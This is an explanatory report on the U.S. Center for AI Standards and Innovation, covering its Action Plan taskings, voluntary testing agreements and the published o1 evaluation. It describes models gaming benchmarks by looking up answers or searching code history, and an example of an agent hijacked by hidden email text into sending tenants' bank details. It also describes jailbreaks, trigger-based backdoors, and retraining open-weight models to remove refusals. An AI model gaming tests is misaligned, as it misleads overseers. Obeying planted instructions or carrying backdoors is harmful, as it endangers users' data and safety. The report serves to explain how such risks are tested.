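# CAISI under the 2025 AI Action Plan: the tasks it was given and what it has delivered

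## What is CAISI, and what does a reader need to know about government testing of AI?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the United States government that tests advanced American and foreign AI models and helps write guidance on how to test and secure them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. The White House then gave it more work in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which sets out the Trump administration's AI policy. CAISI counts seventeen "taskings" in the plan, ranging from research on AI security to analysis of global competition in AI. The center has offices in San Francisco and Washington and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what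 its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*.

The Biden administration set the center up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and the White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), gives both dates. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". That autumn the center took its current name, which is also the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its studies under the Action Plan carry the earlier name, CAISI.

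### Measurement without regulatory power

NIST, founded in 1901, is the country's national measurement institute. Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* calls it a "non-regulatory" agency that coordinates the government's work on technical standards with the private sector's. Companies choose whether to adopt the results. Congress told NIST to write its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, but no company has to use it. Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst at the information company Wolters Kluwer, attributed NIST's good standing with both parties to this approach. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," he told News From The States.

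CAISI has the same limits. It cannot license an AI model, order a company to change one, or stop a release. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests vehicles, shares the data with the public and then sets national safety standards. CAISI only does the testing, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

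Federal law does not require developers to give CAISI access to their models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to certain powerful models, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require review before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would submit their models to the National Security Agency, so CAISI would not necessarily run the tests even if review became mandatory.

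CAISI therefore works through voluntary agreements, contracts under which a developer chooses to give it access. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, also covers Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It describes agreements under which government testers see models before the public does and may continue testing them afterwards. Their findings can lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides both whether to submit a model and whether to act on the results. Even a large developer can stay out, at least for a time. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June 2026 that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

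Gottheimer objects that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, presumably because a company has the least reason to cooperate when it expects the findings to hurt it. But companies may share more with an agency that cannot punish them. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is stronger, because the public sees the agreements but seldom the refusals.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

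An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well it resists attack. For example, a tester might plant one security flaw in the program behind a small online shop, give the program to a model fifty times with the same instruction to find the flaw, and count the successes. The result might be thirty-one successes in fifty tries. A colleague's impression that the model "seems good at security" doesn't count as an evaluation because it doesn't come from a structured test. The tester repeats the task because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

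Testers usually grade thousands of such answers with software or a second large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, rather than by hand. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that automatic grading can handle large numbers of results and treats different models alike.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the same tester could collect 200 programs, plant a flaw in each, and give a point whenever a model names the faulty line. Suppose one model earns 120 points, or 60 percent, and another earns 112, or 56 percent. The scores are comparable because both models faced the same tasks under the same rule, but it would be rash to call the first model better. If the 200 programs are a random sample of the programs the tester cares about, chance alone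 can move a score of 60 percent by about seven points either way. NIST has worked on stating this uncertainty more exactly in a statistical study, NIST AI 800-3, which used the scores of 22 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on three real benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. For example, a company planning a 1 June release might give CAISI the model on 4 May. If the testers found within two weeks that the model could write a working attack on a common office router, they would tell the company, which could retrain the model, add a filter, postpone the launch, or release on 1 June anyway. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including those done before and after release, and NIST said some of the models were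 still unreleased.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. If the developer later finds that the model gives good advice on making a poison, it can delete the file from its own site, but no update will reach the copies people have already downloaded. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement, because its testers can download the model like anyone else. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 and which CAISI has assessed.

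AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, using tools such as a browser, an email account or the ability to run code. A landlord might ask an agent to read the week's emails from tenants, book a plumber for each leak and tell the tenants when the plumber is coming. CAISI describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns, responding to the results of each action, to solve problems such as debugging software. Grading an agent's work is harder than grading answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the end state, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and so miss serious mistakes along the way.

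Agents can also reach the right end state in a way the tester did not mean to allow. NIST cites SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair bugs in real software. Users discovered that some agents had searched the project's stored history for information about the later state of the code. The testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance dropped by about 15 percent once it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks. NIST does not ask whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because either way the result no longer shows what the tester wanted to know.

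*AgentDojo-Inspect*, a set of test software from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, defines agent hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, so that the agent takes unintended, harmful actions. In the landlord example, someone posing as a tenant sends an email about a dripping tap, with a line in white letters on a white background that tells the reader to forward all tenants' bank details to an outside address. A person would not see the line, but the agent reads it along with everything else. If the agent cannot tell the landlord's instructions from a stranger's, it sends the bank details.

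### Capabilities and safeguards

CAISI tests both whether a model can help with a cyberattack and whether it will refuse to, and the two require different tests. For example, testers might ask for code that would break into a hospital's appointment server. To measure capability, they remove the model's refusals or work around them, give it good tools and several attempts, and count how often the code works, perhaps six times in ten. To measure the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, they test the model as the public will get it. It might refuse 97 of 100 plain requests, but only 40 of 100 that use a jailbreak, a disguise such as claiming to be preparing a class exercise.

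How often a model refuses and how much harm it could do have to be measured separately. A model may refuse nearly everything and still be able to do great harm once somebody gets past the refusals, or refuse nothing and be harmless because its code never runs. NIST explained in May 2026 that this is why developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

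The two measurements also tend to err in opposite directions. A model may fail a capability test because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and the international network's document treats it as a separate step. Unless the model cheated, a capability score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do. A refusal rate is closer to an upper bound on how reliably the model refuses, because it covers only the tricks that the testers thought of, and attackers will think of others. The refusal rate is even less informative for open-weight models, because people who have the parameters can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and its capabilities remain.

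CAISI's December 2025 project list puts evaluations of cyber, chemistry and biology capabilities under one heading, and under another the study of how easily jailbreaks and hidden instructions defeat a system. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, similarly described the company's agreement with CAISI as work to test its models and "assess safeguards", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The written guidance has leaned toward capabilities. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a draft on how to run benchmarks. The draft concentrates on capabilities, though NIST noted in it that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers urged NIST to widen that scope, arguing that accuracy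 alone is not a sufficient goal.

### What counts as started and what counts as delivered

This report covers what the White House and the Commerce Department asked CAISI to do, what CAISI has done about it, and how an outsider can tell. The last question has to be answered first, because "CAISI is working on it" can describe anything from one meeting to a finished standard. CAISI's work leaves three kinds of public evidence: published documents, signed agreements and reported results.

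A task counts as started when there is dated, public evidence of work on it, such as a request for comment or a draft. For example, in January 2026 CAISI used the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, to ask the public for information on the security of AI agents, and NIST took comments on its benchmark draft until 31 March. A task counts as delivered only when the product it calls for is finished, which for a guideline means the final text.

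Signing an agreement completes a task only if the task was to make one. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to establish voluntary agreements with AI developers, and the contracts of May 2026 carry out that instruction. NIST also lists two other agreements among the center's news, one with the nonprofit OpenMined for joint research and one with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI when federal agencies buy it. Those two are a start on the work they cover, but none of these agreements shows that any testing has been done.

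The strongest evidence that CAISI has carried out a testing task is a reported result that names the model and states what CAISI found, like the one from its April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is weaker evidence. CAISI probably did a good deal of testing, but outsiders cannot check the quality of any test without its findings, so the figure alone counts as a start on the task.

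Some of CAISI's tasks are ongoing. It cannot finish assessing Chinese models while Chinese companies keep releasing them, so this report counts such a task as delivered only up to the date of the last public result. CAISI shares other tasks with several agencies. For example, the White House recommended that NIST, CAISI, the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies together create technical standards for high-security data centers. If the Defense Department alone published such a standard, that would carry out the recommendation but would not be evidence that CAISI had contributed.

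These tests will miss some of what the center does. Its agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. CAISI may have worked on tasks that left no public trace, but nobody outside the government can confirm it.

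## What exactly did the Action Plan and later directives ask CAISI to do?

CAISI counts seventeen "taskings" in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a 28-page document divided into short policy chapters. Each chapter gives a brief argument, then lists "Recommended Policy Actions", many of which name the agencies that should carry them out. Seventeen of these actions name CAISI, but one appears twice, word for word, so the center has sixteen different tasks. The table follows the Plan's order.

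| No. | Heading in the Plan | Task | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values | Study frontier models from China for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish evaluations "as appropriate" | Leads |
| 2 | Enable AI Adoption | Gather and pass on intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security | Collaborates with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and two White House offices |
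| 3 | Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs | Start a program to understand how models work inside, keep them under control and make them harder to attack | Collaborates; DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, leads |
| 4 | Same heading | Organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses | Coordinates jointly with four other agencies and academic partners |
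| 5 | Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem | Publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems | Takes part as a unit of NIST |
| 6 | Same heading | Hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they know about building evaluations | Convenes |
| 7 | Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations | Help leading American developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats | Shares the lead with Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies |
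| 8 | Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage | Create technical standards for such data centers | Shares the lead, as a unit of NIST, with Defense, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council |
| 9 | Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity | Set up a center through which critical industries share warnings about threats to AI security | Collaborates; Homeland Security leads |
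| 10 | Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications | Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Advises; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads |
| 11 | Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response | Work with industry to bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams | Takes part as a unit of NIST, which leads |
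| 12 | Same heading | Revise the federal playbooks for cyber incidents so that agencies' security chiefs consult CAISI, among others | Advises |
| 13 | Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models (heading shortened) | Evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers | Leads |
| 14 | Same heading | Assess adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and assess the state of international competition | Leads |
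| 15 | Same heading | Recruit leading AI researchers to federal agencies | One of several agencies that should hire |
| 16 | Same heading | Build, maintain and update national-security evaluations | Collaborates with national security agencies and research institutions |
| 17 | Invest in Biosecurity | The previous action again, in identical words | Collaborates |

### The tasks in CAISI's own hands

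CAISI leads only three of the sixteen tasks. The broadest is to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, chiefly the help they might give with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House argues that American models are worth testing because they are ahead of foreign ones, so their risks are likely to show what foreign adversaries will soon have. If testers find that an American model can plan an attack on a water utility, utilities have some time to prepare before a foreign model can do the same. The action calls for work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so it depends on the voluntary agreements.

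CAISI also leads the assessment of adversaries' AI systems in American infrastructure and the wider economy. Testers are to look for security holes, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger switches on. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs for everyone except the staff of one defense contractor. Under the same action, CAISI is to assess how capable American and adversary systems are, how widely people have adopted foreign ones, and the state of international competition. Some of this work, such as finding out how many American companies have built products on a Chinese model, is closer to market research than testing.

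The evaluation of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points is narrower, covering only what one country's models tell their users. The White House put it in the chapter on free speech. It is the only one of the three for which the White House mentions publication, and even then CAISI may publish "as appropriate", so CAISI could complete the other two without publishing anything.

CAISI probably has more control over the pace of its work on Chinese models than on American ones, because many Chinese models are open-weight and CAISI can test them without an agreement.

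The only meetings CAISI was asked to convene are on evaluations, for federal agencies and the research community. Holding them is the only one of its tasks with a set frequency, which should make it the easiest to check.

### The tasks CAISI shares

In three of the Plan's actions, the White House assigns work to NIST "including CAISI" on evaluation guidelines, data-center standards and a partnership on incident response. The wording doesn't specify who inside NIST does the work, and law firms have read it differently. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* attributes the incident-response task to CAISI alone, while McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* lists NIST among the leaders on data-center standards and leaves CAISI out. CAISI might therefore have done much or little of the work on any finished NIST guideline on these subjects.

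The White House named CAISI as one of several joint leaders of the effort to protect AI developers from threats such as a foreign hacker or a disgruntled employee copying the parameters of an unreleased model. The other leaders are the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and "other appropriate members" of the intelligence community. The White House put none of them in charge of the others, and with that many leaders, each can reasonably wait for another to begin.

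On other tasks, CAISI supplies expertise to a larger agency. DARPA would run the research program on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, and Homeland Security would run the center for sharing threat warnings. CAISI can contribute only if the program and the center start.

The action on building national-security evaluations covers developing the tests, while the similar task that CAISI leads covers testing the models. Developing the tests means writing questions, building simulated networks and replacing both when they become too easy for newer models. CAISI does this with the national security agencies, which know things about weapons that a civilian unit doesn't. The plan repeats the action under biosecurity, which may be a signal that the tests should cover biology or may be a copying error. The repeated text doesn't mention biology or add any duty.

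CAISI's smallest roles are advisory. It would advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, and under the revised incident playbooks, an agency's chief information security officer would have to consult CAISI and other offices. CAISI can't start the second task because the playbooks belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security. CAISI is also one of the employers listed in the recommendation to recruit AI researchers, along with the Energy and Defense departments, NIST and the intelligence agencies.

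### What the White House gave to NIST as a whole

Nine further actions name NIST but not CAISI. The best known is to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is also to lead efforts on national AI standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, including measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. It shares the lead on the science of measuring and evaluating AI models with the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies.

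The Action Plan also gives NIST a role in several other recommendations. The Commerce Department is to convene the NIST AI Consortium to work on measurement. NIST is to "consider" turning its program for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline for forensic work. It should support regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI tools, and help the Defense Department refine its frameworks for responsible AI. It is also among the agencies that should invest in automated laboratories and help create a financial market for computing power.

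None of these counts as a CAISI task, though some work is hard to classify. A NIST paper on the statistics of benchmarks, for example, could contribute to both the science of measurement and the guidelines for agencies, but the White House named CAISI only for the guidelines.

### No task on AI agents

The Plan does not mention AI agents. It comes closest with the hackathon and the DARPA program, which concern attacks on AI systems in general. The chapter on secure design cites data poisoning and privacy attacks as examples, but not agent hijacking. The Plan assigns a proving ground for "AI & Autonomous Systems" to the Defense Department.

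In the week the Plan was released, Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wanted the DARPA program to study interactions between multiple agents, which he thought industry was neglecting. When CAISI asked the public about the security of AI agents in January 2026, it was acting on something other than the Plan, most likely the broader instruction on AI security that Lutnick had given it before the Plan came out.

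### How much force the Plan has

The Plan is advice from the White House to the rest of the executive branch. Its introduction calls its contents "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", and three of the President's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed it. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a plan but did not turn the plan's recommendations into orders. McDermott calls the document nonbinding, though a few paragraphs later the firm writes that the Plan "specifically requires" the change to the risk framework, which is also only a recommendation.

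None of the seventeen actions assigned to CAISI has a deadline. The White House attached no money to them, and only Congress could have given the center new legal powers. IAPS noted in July 2025 that Congress had not written CAISI into law, though members had proposed bills to do so.

The Action Plan uses stronger language where the White House wanted to make something mandatory. Its biosecurity chapter recommends requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and creating enforcement mechanisms instead of relying on voluntary attestation. The plan recommends no comparable requirement for the developers whose models CAISI is supposed to test.

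CAISI's staff could not ignore the recommendations. They work for a department whose secretary answers to the President, and the center itself calls the recommendations "taskings", a word for orders. The lack of legal force matters more when a task isn't done, because no company or member of the public can hold CAISI to a recommendation, and another agency that shares a task can let it lapse without breaking a rule.

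### Lutnick's list of functions

Seven weeks before the Plan came out, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) had already set out what CAISI would do. The press release, dated 3 June, made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. A company that wanted to know whether its new model could help someone make a chemical weapon would thus have one office to call, instead of trying the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments in turn. The release listed six functions:

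- develop guidelines and best practices with the rest of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
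- lead assessments of what American and adversary AI systems can do, how far foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition stands;
- lead assessments of the vulnerabilities and foreign influence that adversaries' systems could bring with them, backdoors included;
- coordinate with other agencies, among them the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence community, on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves;
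- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory for American dominance of international AI standards.

NIST (2025) repeated the main points to its outside advisory committee that month, including that CAISI would stay within NIST.

The Plan combines Lutnick's two functions on adversaries' systems into a single action, in almost the same words, so its drafters probably worked from his list. Elsewhere, the Plan widens CAISI's testing mandate, at least on paper. Lutnick limited the evaluations that CAISI leads to unclassified ones and to demonstrable risks. The Plan omits both limits, adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and refers to "novel" risks that models may pose "in the near future".

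The Action Plan leaves out some of the tasks that the June statement gave CAISI. It does not mention the role of main contact for industry or the voluntary agreements, although a partnership with developers would require something like them. It assigns advocacy in international bodies to the State and Commerce departments without mentioning CAISI. The June statement is the better basis for work on the security of agents, since guidelines for "AI systems" can cover agents without naming them.

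Like the Plan, the press release was not a law or regulation, and it set no dates and promised no money. But it came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains NIST, so for CAISI's staff it was closer to a direct instruction than the Plan was. A later secretary could easily change the list of tasks.

Lutnick's explanation was harder to follow than his list. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said CAISI would make sure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have meant to drop an old set of standards and keep a new one, but he didn't identify either.

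### How analysts read the role in July 2025

Outside analysts mostly welcomed CAISI's part in the Plan, and their doubts were about whether the government would follow through. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, praised the national-security evaluations and the emphasis on standards but warned that the Plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* also approved of keeping the government at the forefront of testing frontier models.

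At IAPS, Shaun Ee and O'Brien called the Plan's seventeen mentions of the center exciting, since its survival had been uncertain until a month and a half earlier. They wanted Congress to fund it properly and establish it in law. Their colleague Jenny Marron saw a more immediate problem. The three executive orders Trump signed with the Plan dealt with exports, data center permits and "woke AI", and none covered the parts on security. She argued that agencies with shrinking budgets and staffs would have to choose among the recommendations, and that those without an order behind them would be easier to drop. This seems the most useful of the early criticisms, because it gives a reason a task might stall even if nobody opposed it.

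Oscar Delaney of IAPS also thought the Plan included too little on transparency from American developers, whose unreleased models may be ahead of anything their adversaries have. CAISI's testing would give the government some information about those models, but only if the developers volunteered it.

The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI's evaluations could reveal risks that other agencies then address under existing law. The White House hints at this when it recommends that regulators explore using evaluations "over time". A company that volunteers a model for testing might therefore be supplying evidence for a future rule, which could make some companies more reluctant to volunteer.

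### Directives after the Plan

The executive orders Marron hoped for were slow to come. The government's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, shows three AI orders in the rest of 2025, with titles about pediatric cancer, a science program called the Genesis Mission, and a national policy framework for AI. An order on the security of frontier models followed on 2 June 2026, more than ten months after the Plan. That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for assessing such models. It involves the Commerce Department only as a party to consult, through the director of NIST, and does not name CAISI.

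Three days later Trump signed a directive on AI in the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to fifteen officials but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI. The directive's subject is close to CAISI's main task, and the Plan had called for the center to work with many of the national security agencies.

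Six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising safety policies, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These are voluntary commitments by the companies, so they gave CAISI no new tasks. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

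The 2026 instructions that directly concerned the center were about its management. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it that spring. By November, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

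## How does CAISI test American frontier models for national-security risks?

CAISI's broadest task under the Action Plan is to evaluate American frontier models for national-security risks. Each evaluation begins with the developer's consent, because the strongest of these models run only on the developers' own computers. Most of the evaluation then happens in private.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

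OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company on 29 August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Under the memoranda, it would receive major new models before and after their public release, and it would work with the companies on ways to evaluate capabilities and risks and to reduce those risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. According to Jackson (2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), the memoranda were not legally binding, so a company that stopped cooperating would probably have faced no legal penalty.

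The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its terms. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Reporters disagreed about which partnerships NIST meant. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified them as those with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described a renegotiated deal with the three new signatories. The first reading is more likely, because the partnerships the government announced in 2024 were with OpenAI and Anthropic.

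Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American frontier developers now took part, but its count leaves out Meta, which the White House was still urging in late June to submit its models.

Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The opening of the announcement survives in the bulletin NIST emailed to subscribers, and Reuters did not report that anyone had cancelled the agreements.

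NIST has described what the agreements allow but did not include their text in either announcement. The agreements provide for access before and after release and for information sharing between the parties. NIST also said they are flexible enough to accommodate rapid advances in AI. It did not say how long before a release a company must provide access (the 30-day window connected with the June 2026 executive order came later), which models the agreements cover, or whether a company may hold one back. It also did not say whether CAISI needs a company's consent to publish a result, which matters to anyone outside the government who wants to check the work.

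### From early access to testing after release

Testers can get access to a model well before it is ready to launch. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the two governments began as consultations and grew into a partnership in which testers got access "at various stages of model development". Early testing gives a developer more time to fix problems, but the version tested may differ from the one released.

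The developer then provides the versions the tests require, some with the safeguards reduced or removed and some with them in place. Knowing how the safeguards are built helps testers evaluate them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic gave government researchers early safeguards, non-public configurations, internal security information and data from its classifiers (programs that screen for harmful requests and answers), none of which a paying customer would have received.

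Some testing may then move to classified settings. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST said only that the agreements allow for it. Classified settings are presumably needed because questions about weapons or the government's own hacking methods can themselves be secret, so a tester cannot send them to a model over an ordinary connection. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

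CAISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. Serious findings are easiest to act on before launch, because a later fix may take something away from customers. Testing can continue after release because products change and users find new ways to get more out of a model. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISI also drew on its secure tests of frontier models when it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

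In May 2026, NIST reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, but it did not name the models, say how many of the tests took place before release, or explain whether tests of two successive versions of one model count as two. A reader therefore can't tell whether CAISI has covered most major American releases or has tested a few of them many times.

### A published example: OpenAI's o1

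The government's published evaluation of OpenAI's o1 shows in detail what such testing involves. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested the model during a limited period before its release on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the tests, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the technical report. The model is now old, and its scores are no guide to what current models can do, but the method is still instructive.

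The two institutes ran separate tests of o1's abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which were already public. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American team with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

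For its cyber test, the American team used Cybench, 40 challenges that Stanford researchers collected from four professional hacking competitions. In each challenge, the contestant must find a hidden string of text, the "flag", by exploiting a weakness that the organizers planted. The testers ran o1 as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, the model replied with a command, and the software ran that command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This continued until the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages. Each model tried each challenge ten times.

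Before the main run, staff tried the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for failures unrelated to the model's ability. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some problems remained in the full tests, so they made more changes using the practice tasks and ran everything again.

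The American team's headline measure was "Pass@10", the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a method worked and try again if it didn't. It is also generous, since a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. On one web challenge, o1 succeeded once in ten tries and a comparison model succeeded six times, yet Pass@10 counts the challenge as solved for both.

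By this measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45 percent), while the best older models, which tied for second place, each solved 14 (35 percent). With only 40 challenges, the uncertainty is large. The institutes calculated a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39), or 8 percentage points, for o1 and 7.6 points for the tied models, so the error bars on the two scores overlap.

The results on individual challenges are somewhat stronger evidence that o1 was ahead, because o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved. Each of the second-placed models failed four challenges that o1 solved. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. Three of the challenges, all in cryptography, were solved only by o1.

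No model solved any of the 16 challenges, out of 40, that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. The institutes said these times were a noisy measure of difficulty, partly because team sizes varied between competitions. The 100-message limit may also have lowered o1's score, since o1 was still solving new challenges late in its runs, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress.

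| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten tries | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks rated for a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks rated for a "cybersecurity apprentice" | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
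| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The British team used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private. Private tasks are harder to write but less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Experts rated each task by the skill it required. Most were for non-experts and apprentices, and only two were at expert level. The technical report lists o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46 percent in its summary but 36 percent in its results. NIST used the lower figure in its overview.

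The American team tested o1 in biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without outside tools, o1 scored below human experts in every category except reading data from tables. Bioinformatics software improved its results, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

The British institute did not publish its biology findings, so only the American ones were available. OpenAI mentioned the two governments' tests in the safety document it released with o1, but noted that they were "not included in this report". The published evaluation also did not cover chemistry. CAISI has since worked on a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, which Scale AI released, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

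### From a score to a judgement about risk

The institutes compared the model with older models and with people, because a score of 45 percent on hacking challenges doesn't by itself show how dangerous a model is. The comparison with older models shows what a release would add, since anyone who wanted help with hacking could already use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison with people, based on competition times and expert ratings, indicates who would benefit. A model that can solve only beginners' tasks might help an amateur but would offer little to a professional or a foreign intelligence service.

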